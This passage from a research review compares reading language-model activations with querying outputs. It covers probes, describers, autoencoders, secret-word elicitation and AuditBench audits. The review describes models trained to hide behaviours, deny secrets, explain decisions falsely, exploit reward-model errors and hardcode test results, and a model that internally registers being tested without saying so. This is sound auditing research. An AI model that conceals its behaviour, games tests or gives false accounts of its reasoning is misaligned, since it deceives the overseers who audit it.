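Asking the models to reason worked better than asking for short replies. When Llama-3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 62% for the 70B version. The person asking would still have to work out which of the 16 attempts to believe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. An answer that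 never appears in 1,000 short replies may therefore appear quickly in response to a different prompt.

### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much of a probe's advantage over a model's answers depends on access to activations. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The rest differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names. The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

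To see whether anything inside the model distinguished the two groups, Villuri and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter where the line between YES and NO falls.

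Villuri and colleagues first tried scoring by the log-odds of YES against NO, which they call the margin, m. Its AUC was 0.887, so the verdict had largely reached the output, though a linear probe on layer 18 did better, at 0.964. The model answered YES every time because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. They then fitted a single threshold, τ, of about 2.93 and counted the answer as YES only if m was greater than τ. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

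Someone querying the model can do much of this without logits. At temperature 1, a margin of 2.93 means that the model outputs NO about 5% of the time, if we ignore all other tokens, so a few hundred samples per conclusion would give a rough estimate of the margin. Putting four worked examples in the prompt takes far less work, and it moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%. When Villuri and colleagues let the model reason at length, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%, so in this case ordinary text recovered as much as the activations did.

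The advantage of the probe also shrank in larger models from the same family:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The remaining gap of 0.008 between probe and margin is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.000 to 0.019.

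Villuri and colleagues also varied the prompts and answer labels across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. Arbitrary labels could instead reverse the margin's ranking of valid and invalid conclusions. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. No threshold can fix that, but reversing every answer would raise the AUC to 0.97, and a few labelled examples would be enough to show that the answers need reversing.

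### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to sort uninformative answers into three regimes. A verdict is miscalibrated if the margin ranks cases well but nearly all the margins fall on one side of the threshold. It is concealed if the probe's AUC is high and the margin's is close to 0.5. It is absent if both AUCs are low, since there is then nothing for a linear probe to find.

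A verdict can be concealed from one margin and still be recoverable through other queries, so their prediction that neither a new threshold nor a better prompt will recover it without internal access is too strong. The margin uses only two logits from the whole vocabulary. The person in the photograph was undetectable in the "yes" and "no" logits but easy to detect in several hundred others. A different question might also lead the model to include the verdict in its answer.

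Another weakness of the logic task was that many false conclusions sounded odd on their own, so a probe could detect them without any logic. The probe's AUC was 0.962 with the premises in the prompt and still 0.817 without them. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped. In those cases, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

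Villuri and colleagues therefore built a maze task in which the candidate answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so true and false positions look alike. A probe given only the stated position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

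On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. The 0.6B model apparently could not track the ant that far, so there was hardly any hidden answer to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. This is the study's best evidence of hidden knowledge, because the margin's AUC was less than half as far above chance as the probe's. The conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the logits holds for the logic task but not for the short mazes.

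The audit doesn't explain away the result of Gekhman and colleagues either. K measures only the order of the scores, and moving a threshold leaves the order unchanged. The two studies also test different abilities, because the logic and maze prompts contain everything needed to work out the answer, whereas the name of someone's spouse has to come from the weights. The audit's tasks are synthetic, all its text is in English, and none of its models exceeds 8 billion parameters, so the shrinking gap may not continue in larger models or carry over to questions about the world.

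### Multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) compared probes with models' answers on a wider range of material. For each set of questions, they trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose.

| Questions | Probe's advantage, Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's advantage, Llama 3.1 8B |
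|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.3 points | 19.6 points |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 9.3 points | 29.3 points |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 2.5 points | 4.1 points |
| MMLU (science and technology) | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | −0.3 points | 0.0 points |

The probe's advantage nearly vanished on most of the sets that test subject knowledge, which are the most relevant to learning facts from a model. It was largest where models tend to give the wrong kind of answer. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the text doesn't contain the answer. Llama chose that option 13 to 27% of the time, depending on the set, while the probe chose it 38 to 51% of the time.

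A probe trained on BBQ answers can learn from the labels that "undetermined" is often correct. Its advantage over the model's own answers may therefore reflect the model's bias against that option, similar to the 0.6B model's bias against NO, more than hidden knowledge. Because the probe is compared with the option the model picks, the result does not show how much of the advantage a fitted correction for each option would recover.

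Park and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was running. Their method makes the smallest change to an activation h that satisfies

W_predᵀ h′ = W_knowᵀ h

where the columns of W_pred and W_know are the weights of the two probes, and h′ is the new activation. (The formula leaves out the probes' constant terms.) After the change, the probe that predicts the model's choice gives the scores that the other probe gave for the correct option. In its strongest version, which amplifies those scores and acts on six layers, the method raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. In Qwen, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, well short of the probe's 80.1%.

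### Unstated steps

A model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, has to determine what a request requires before choosing a tool, but its output rarely includes this step. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the step in four open models. They classified requests by whether each one needs outside information, needs calculation or other processing, or changes something, as booking a flight does. They then applied linear probes to the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

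The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 94% of 920 test requests. When Choo and colleagues gave the same model four worked examples and asked it to classify the requests, it got 68% right. In the other three models, the gap ranged from 25 to 38 percentage points.

A simple classifier that never used the language model got 86% right from short sequences of words and letters in the requests. That reduces the activations' advantage to about 8 points, and the model's own answers were less accurate than this classifier. The activations did contain information that the text classifiers missed, since on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 58 to 62% and the best text classifier only 39%.

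The rest of the 26-point gap may be partly due to definitions. Choo and colleagues count "find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing, even if the person means to book a room. The probes could learn such conventions from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had a written description and four examples. Giving the model more examples or further training might close much of the gap.

The study also did not test whether the models use these properties when they choose a tool, so the information it found may or may not serve as an unstated step. Output queries could help test this. If changing a request so that it needs outside information makes the model call a search engine, the model is responding to that property in some form, whatever it answers when asked to classify the request.

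### Checking what a probe has found

One check is to train the same probe on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a version in which each word typically gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising words, so a high score on this control task means that its score on the real task may also reflect memorisation.

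Shuffled labels serve a similar purpose in Kirin (2026), *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, so a probe can read the same layer at several stages of the computation. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers, where chance was 28%. Even with shuffled labels, the probes scored 33 to 42%, for reasons Kirin could not identify. Early in the first loop, a probe with the true labels scored 40%, which is 12 points above chance but only 6 points above its shuffled-label control.

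A probe should also be tested on material that differs in kind from its training examples. Villuri and colleagues filled in each of 30 logical structures with 20 topics, and always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data. A random split of the examples might have let the probe detect the structure instead of checking the logic. Kirin reports making a similar mistake in earlier work, where related examples in both the training and test data inflated the results.

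When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions instead of answering YES or NO, probes on the activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. But ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted this as well or better. For the 4B model, with careful marking, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. When the models failed, they usually wrote fragments, which any reader could see. The activations may still have contained information that the text did not, but this experiment could not show it.

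Kirin's main experiment shows that the evidence for reading activations can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. A probe used a looped model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those 48 tokens and 0.770 for a second language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text.

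Part of the signal was the difficulty of the question. On a new set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities and facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, gave an AUC of 0.681, and the activations gave 0.683. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs and the text reader did so in 72%, so both the activations and the text indicated how the reasoning would end.

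The same kind of check, a classifier that sees only the questions and candidate answers, would be useful for the probe of Gekhman and colleagues. They trained the probe on right answers that were the models' top answers and matched the spelling in a database, and on wrong answers sampled randomly at a high temperature. The probe might partly learn to tell a clean database name from a stray sample, and the true answers they added to the lists came from the same database. The classifier would show how well this shortcut alone separates right answers from wrong ones.

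Comparisons between what a model encodes and what it expresses must also use the same measure for both. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OLMo 2 models encode rare facts with 84% "separability" but express them only 54% of the time. The first figure is a probe's average score on correct answers and the second is an accuracy, so the 30-point difference does not measure how much the models encode but do not express.

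None of these controls establishes that a model uses what a probe reads. To test this, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model then behaves as if the fact were different. The method of Park and colleagues is an intervention, but it changes the activation only along the directions that predict the model's choice. The higher accuracy shows that those directions influence the answer, but not that the model was using the directions from which the other probe read the correct option.

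Kirin tried to improve a looped model's answers by pushing its activations in directions found by probes, and by giving it extra loops on questions that a probe marked as hard. Neither worked, so the claim that the model uses the probed information remains unsupported. A different intervention might have succeeded, so the failures don't prove that the model doesn't use it.

As the toxicity example showed, someone who only wants facts does not need to test whether the model uses the information in its activations. That test matters for the stronger claim that the model computed the answer for use in its own processing and then did not give it.

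## What reading activations adds at a fixed budget

A probe may outperform a model's answers only because its user had more information. For instance, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on labelled answers, but the output scores they compared it with were not trained this way. A fairer test would give two analysts the same answers from a model, let one of them also read its activations, and compare how much each can work out.

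### Equal budgets and equal analysts

Both analysts need the same number of output queries, and preferably the same queries. Otherwise the analyst who reads activations may do better only because the tool came with better queries. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. The analysts should also be equally skilled, which researchers can arrange by using the same language model for both.

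Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much looking inside can help. Suppose the analysts have to predict a model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. Both have D, the record of queries and answers so far, and V, any explanation the model gave. Only one has W, a reading of the model's internals on the same queries. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the data in brackets and X, then

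0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Reading activations can raise accuracy by at most the square root of half the extra information that the reading provides about the answer, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, a reading that adds 0.01 bits can raise accuracy by at most 5.9 percentage points.

The gain can't be negative, because an analyst can ignore W. It also has an upper limit. The best analyst always predicts the likelier answer, so accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between the probability of "yes" and ½. Seeing W changes that probability, and accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality limits that average by how much information W adds about the answer.

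If the queries cover every possible input, D already contains Y, so the gain from W is zero. With an unlimited budget, a model's internals therefore add nothing for someone who only wants to predict its outputs, but they can still help someone who wants to learn about toxic compounds or how the network works.

The bound also assumes a perfect analyst. A real analyst can gain more than the bound allows, because reading activations may make usable information that was already in D but hard to extract.

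### Ten queries and a planted rule

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions according to rules that the analysts didn't know. In one scenario, each input described a car by ten fields, such as its brand, colour and price, and the model had to say whether to buy it. Each rule depended on one to four of these fields. A two-field rule, for example, might recommend new cars below one price and used cars below another.

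A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to explain each decision truthfully, and the rest learned to explain it falsely by naming fields the rule never used.

Zhong and colleagues gave an analyst, GPT-5.1, a model's decisions on ten randomly chosen inputs and had it write down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs, and the researchers counted how often the result matched the model's own decision. In some runs, they also gave the analyst the model's explanations of the ten decisions, or a reading of the model's internals on the same ten inputs.

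| What the analyst had besides ten decisions | No explanations | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP), a modified gradient | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Intermediate activations read through U | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
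| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal method. When they gave no explanations, RelP raised accuracy by 4.7 points, and it helped about as much when the explanations were false. An analyst who relied on the false explanations did slightly worse than one who saw only the decisions.

Reading activations helped most when queries were scarce. With three queries instead of ten, RelP was about ten points ahead of queries alone, and the gap narrowed as the budget grew towards 50. The gap had to close eventually because the target was the model's own decisions.

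RelP was better at finding which fields mattered than at finding the exact rule. For four-field rules its accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for the queries alone and about 50% for guessing. Zhong and colleagues also scored how well the fields in the analyst's rule matched those in the real one, and here RelP scored 57% and the queries alone 34%. Ten examples were apparently too few to find the thresholds, even for an analyst who knew which fields mattered.

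Some of the gain probably came from the analyst's poor use of the queries. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that had no access to internals but was given the form of the rules. It generated many such rules, kept those consistent with the ten decisions, and predicted by vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1% without explanations, which cuts RelP's lead to 2.6 points. On the models with false explanations, it scored 78.5%, almost level with RelP's 78.7%. GPT-5.1 wasn't given the form of the rules, so RelP might also have done better with that hint.

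### Hidden knowledge or a cheaper experiment?

Only the gradient methods reliably helped. To compute a gradient, Zhong and colleagues took the margin Δ between the logits for "yes" and "no" and measured how it would respond to a small change in each token's starting vector e:

score of token t = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

They added up the scores of the tokens that made up each field. A high total suggests that the decision depends on that field.

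A plain gradient describes how the output responds to the input, so enough queries with real-valued inputs can reveal the same information. For example, networks A and C agree on every real-valued input, so they also have the same gradients wherever gradients exist, even though only A computes AND.

Users of a language model can't submit arbitrary vectors, but they can change one field at a time and see whether the decision changes. With ten inputs of ten fields each, testing every field takes 100 more queries. Computing the gradients takes ten backward passes, each using about as much compute as two ordinary runs. The gain from gradients is better evidence of an efficient way to run an experiment than of hidden knowledge.

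RelP is harder to classify because it changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network, so its scores may depend on how the network computes its function as well as on which function it computes. RelP beat plain gradients by 1.1 to 3.6 points, but the study doesn't establish whether the gain came from extra information or from a less noisy estimate of the same sensitivities.

Better queries might also have closed the gap. Zhong and colleagues chose the queries at random and name adaptive querying as a next step. Suppose a decision depends on whether one number exceeds a threshold near the middle of its range. Ten random queries narrow the threshold to an interval averaging about 18% of the range, whereas ten queries that each halve the remaining interval narrow it to 0.1%.

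This report treats gradients as requiring weight access. The methods that come closest to only reading activations performed within about a point of queries alone. One of them, the logit lens, applies the readout matrix U to intermediate activations to see which tokens get the highest logits. For the car models, the field being scored explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. For RelP, whether the rule used the field explained 56%.

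The tools failed to pick out the information even though the activations must have carried whatever the decision needed, since each model followed its rule at least 95% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the analyst, including ones based on hidden states and attention weights. The best was only one or two points more accurate than RelP, so there was probably no easy improvement to find, but a supervised probe trained across many such models might do better.

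### Putting activations into words

The logit lens mostly returned information already in the prompt. Methods that use a second language model to describe activations in words can have the same problem, and it can be harder to detect because the descriptions are fluent.

Li and colleagues found that such a describer did no better than the same model reading the text, and that another model could partly reconstruct the text from the activations. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, they gave this imperfect reconstruction, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions. It averaged 64% correct across the six question types, the same as the better describer. The describer could therefore have been working out the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

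To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught one model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, then questioned a describer that had never learned these facts. When both the names and the answers were made up, the describer scored zero on every type of question.

They also tested the reverse case, in which the describer had learned the facts. Its accuracy averaged 24% when the model being read had learned them too, and 27% when it had not. (Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would sometimes succeed.) A faithful description of a model that had not learned the facts should have contained none of them, so the describer was evidently reporting facts it had learned itself.

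This is a serious problem for the describers that Li and colleagues tested, but better training reduces it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on about a million examples of several kinds, including answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting nearby text. This training used activations only from the original models. Karvonen and colleagues then taught copies of those models facts about 100 invented people, and had the describers read the copies' activations on prompts containing only a name.

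The describers for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer. The describer for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. Since neither the prompt nor the describer contained the facts, the improvement is good evidence that activations carry knowledge from the weights and that a general-purpose describer can recover some of it.

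However, the open models answered over 80% of the questions correctly when asked directly. The facts could not be learned from the prompt alone, but they were easy to get by querying the models. The same models' accuracy fell almost to chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions as yes-or-no questions.

The describers also guess when an activation gives them little information, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. A leading question may produce a plausible answer that isn't based on the activation.

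Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. They trained one copy of a model to write a description z of an activation h, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training tries to make the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. The finished pairs of models preserved 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. A description could contain fewer than 500 tokens, and many of the training passages were longer than that, so the describer could not simply copy out its input, although it sometimes quoted parts of it.

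This objective doesn't require every statement in a description to be true. One description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that the passage never cited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contained such inventions at a substantial rate, which more training didn't reduce. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true. But these checks apply to statements about the input, which anyone can verify by reading it. Statements about the model's own processing are the valuable ones, and they are much harder to check.

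One way to check these descriptions is to change the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is fair evidence that the description had captured a plan the model was using.

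It is less clear that the descriptions revealed anything questions could not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their numerical tests. They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had a description that referred to testing, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing in its text. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. But they didn't compare the descriptions with the model's answers when asked afterwards whether the transcript came from a test.

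They prefer the descriptions because a later question lets the model draw conclusions it had not drawn while responding, and because the model might not answer honestly. Both concerns are reasonable, but only an experiment could settle how much a later question would have failed to reveal.

In the most direct test, an AI investigator audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a made-up Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The model had also learned to exploit those errors. The investigator had to discover that the model knew about the errors and was exploiting them. Investigators with the descriptions sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

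However, the describer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned of the Oxford study. Given what Li and colleagues found, a mention of the study might have come from the describer's weights rather than the activation. Such a mention is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because both models learned it from the same documents, but it isn't clean evidence about what the activation contained. The descriptions also didn't help investigators find more of the model's individual odd behaviours. They raised the success rate of investigators who could search all the training data, but not of those who could search only the documents from the first stage of training, where the made-up study was easy to find.

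Reading activations also uses compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write and covers one activation at one position. The same compute could run many short output queries, so an analyst on a fixed budget has to choose between them.

### Secrets and hidden behaviours

Several groups have compared the two approaches on models trained to know something they deny knowing when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of such models. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one adapts its advice to the user's gender. They then asked a smaller language model to guess the secret from a transcript, with or without extra evidence.

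Internal readings helped with most transcripts of ordinary conversation. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the model before it learned the secret. These helped little or not at all, so most of the useful evidence came from what the model had learned.

When the transcript consisted of a direct question and a refusal, questioning the model worked better than reading its activations. The most successful questioning methods gave the model the beginning of a sentence and let it continue. They revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, but almost no method revealed the secret word. For the instruction and gender, reading activations worked better than using the transcript alone but much less well than the best questioning methods. A model can refuse a question without working out the secret, so its activations on that prompt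 may not contain it.

In the first version of the study, internal methods recovered the secret word better than output-based methods did. Cywiński and colleagues later traced this advantage to the training data, which contained little besides material related to the secret and so left unusually strong traces of it in the models' activations. The advantage disappeared once they mixed in ten times as much unrelated material.

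The ranking changed again when Karvonen and colleagues tried better tools, their describers, on the same three kinds of secret, with training data diluted in the same way. The describers found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and beat the best questioning method on two of the three tasks. The exception was presumably the encoded instruction, where the describer reached 59%. A result that favours questions or activations may therefore be reversed when someone improves the other method.

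Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it doesn't admit to. One behaviour is praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and another is a subtle bias against AI regulation. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify the behaviour using one of 13 sets of tools, the simplest of which was ordinary conversation. It investigated every model 16 times with each set and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

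| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Questioning methods did best overall. On the easiest group of models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best questioning tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest models, most tools of either kind made the investigator slightly worse, and none improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

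AuditBench limited how much the investigator could write but did not fix the number of queries. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts and ran the target on all of them. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three ways of prompting were no better than ordinary conversation. Much of the tools' success therefore seems to have come from the number and variety of their prompts. An internal tool might also have done better with equally varied inputs, since most of the internal tools read activations from only 50 general prompts.

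The investigator's skill also mattered. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each tool's output separately and found that a tool could reveal the behaviour without helping the investigator identify it. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have followed the clue, so a low score for an internal tool doesn't show that the activations contained no useful information.

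Internal tools also clearly helped in some cases. With a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation and in 14 using activation oracles, the describers from Karvonen and colleagues. But with each of two questioning tools, the investigator found it in 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had that model write the user's messages, however, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated them with how it treated others.

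### Knowledge that nobody planted for the test

Experimenters plant secrets so that they can check guesses against a known answer. The planted fact has usually affected the model's outputs, because they trained the model to act on it by giving hints, following the instruction or making the decision. These experiments therefore can't test whether activations contain facts that never reach any output. And because the experimenters already know the fact, the experiments show little about how an analyst would recognise one that nobody knew to look for.

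Planting may also make internal methods look better than they are. The first result for the secret word is an example. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave traces that are easier to read than those of behaviour a model learned gradually.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already withheld knowledge, so they did not need to plant any. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often refuse questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the information. The researchers wrote 90 questions on such subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model.

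Changing the prompt brought out many of these facts. Two of the most effective changes were showing the model truthful answers on other subjects and having it continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. Further training on honest answers to unrelated questions was also among the most effective methods, though it requires more than output access. Some false answers remained whatever the researchers tried.

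They also tested whether an analyst could tell which of the model's answers were false. Asking the model to judge its own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored one. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and used less compute, but they revealed little that a well-chosen question did not.

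## Extracting knowledge from models that exceed human experts

The people who planted secrets in models knew what an investigator should find. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a model don't know the answer in advance, which makes it harder to ask the right question, recognise the answer and check it.

It is hard to ask a model about something human experts don't know, because the question has to use concepts they already have. A toxicologist can ask a model whether a compound is toxic, or train a probe on compounds of known toxicity, because toxicologists already have the concept of toxicity. If the model has learned to sort compounds by a property that nobody has named, the toxicologist can't ask about that property or label compounds to train a probe for it.

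Even when a model outputs the right answer, people may take it for a mistake. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move was exceptionally strong, but it surprised both Lee and the commentators.

Other surprising answers are wrong, and agreement between models is not a sufficient check. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, gave three structure predictors a natural variant of human myoglobin that lacks two of the protein's helices. All three predicted that the rest would fold as it does in the full protein, to within about one ten-billionth of a metre. That fold is improbable because it would expose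 water-repelling parts that the missing helices normally cover. Reading activations would not obviously have exposed the error, since a probe shows what a model has computed, whether or not it is true.

### When the output carries its own evidence

Mathematics largely avoids these problems. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of long-open problems and wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof states the theorem exactly and derives it from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid under Lean's rules, regardless of who or what wrote it.

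Mathematicians had posed the questions long before, and the proof assistant's kernel determines whether a proposed proof is correct. People can therefore get the knowledge from the output alone, without trusting the model, working out whether it believes the theorem, or looking at its activations.

A checker also makes up for a model's unreliability. If a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker can identify it among the failures. Gekhman and colleagues had no such checker for factual questions, so they used a probe to pick out right answers, and the probe made mistakes.

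People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a wrong definition can make a hard problem trivial. A proof also shows that a theorem is true, but not necessarily how someone could have found the proof. A model that proves hard theorems may have learned which approaches suit which problems. Mathematicians would like to know that too, and the finished proof may not contain it, but they could ask the model for its reasoning, or for more proofs, before turning to its activations.

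Few other fields have anything like the kernel. Testing a claim about a protein may take months in a laboratory, so a scientist needs good reasons for testing one claim over another.

### Which parts of a protein touch

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once linked, that folds into a compact shape. Residues far apart along the chain can end up touching, and a list of these contacts gives a lot of information about the shape.

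ESM-2 is a language model trained to predict masked residues in protein sequences. It outputs logits for the 20 amino acids at each position, so its output doesn't directly show which residues touch. But when two residues touch, a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other, so the two positions tend to change together over evolution. A model that has learned this pattern will change its predictions at one position when someone alters the other.

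Zhang and colleagues measured this with what they call the categorical Jacobian. They replaced the residue at position i with each other amino acid b, and recorded how far the logit of every amino acid a moved at every position j:

J(i, b; j, a) = zⱼ(a) with b at position i − zⱼ(a) for the original sequence

After centring these numbers, they combined the ones for each pair of positions into a single strength:

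Sᵢⱼ = √(Σ J(i, b; j, a)²), summed over all a and b

Some positions respond strongly to everything, so a final correction subtracts what the averages for i and j would predict:

Cᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − (average of row i × average of column j) / overall average

The highest values of C are the predicted contacts.

For a protein of 300 residues, this takes 19 × 300 = 5,700 runs, plus one for the original sequence. Trying every pair of mutations would take about 16 million runs, and every triple about 31 billion, or almost a year at a thousand runs a second. Single mutations are enough for contacts because each run returns logits for the whole chain, so changing one residue shows its effect on all the others. Single mutations would not reveal an interaction among three residues, and looking for one would take the 16 million runs that cover every pair.

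Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins of known structure. For each protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs of residues that lie far apart in the chain and counted how many touch. The Jacobian was right 80% of the time. A standard statistical method, which compares related sequences without a language model, was right 67% of the time. A contact head, which other researchers had trained on known contacts to predict contacts from ESM-2's attention weights, was right 87% of the time.

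So the outputs contain most of the information the contact head uses from the model's activations, even though no single output identifies a contact. Recovering it depended on the choice of query, and accuracy was best when the researchers swapped in a different amino acid. Very small changes to the numerical code for a residue barely changed ESM-2's outputs, so a gradient would have been a poor substitute for these swaps.

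### One run instead of thousands

Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, found a way to get the contacts with much less computation. Each attention head in ESM-2 computes a table of how much every position draws on every other. These tables are intermediate values, like activations, and reading them requires the same kind of access. Thorstenson ranked the heads by how well their tables matched the known contacts of ten proteins, then averaged the tables of the best ten heads. After that, each new protein requires a single run of the model.

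A model may score well on proteins whose close relatives were in its training data. To limit this, Thorstenson started with 553 proteins whose structures were published after the main models' training data had been collected, and removed those that closely resembled known sequences. Only 56 remained. Thorstenson then dropped the short ones and used ten to choose the heads, which left 29 for the test.

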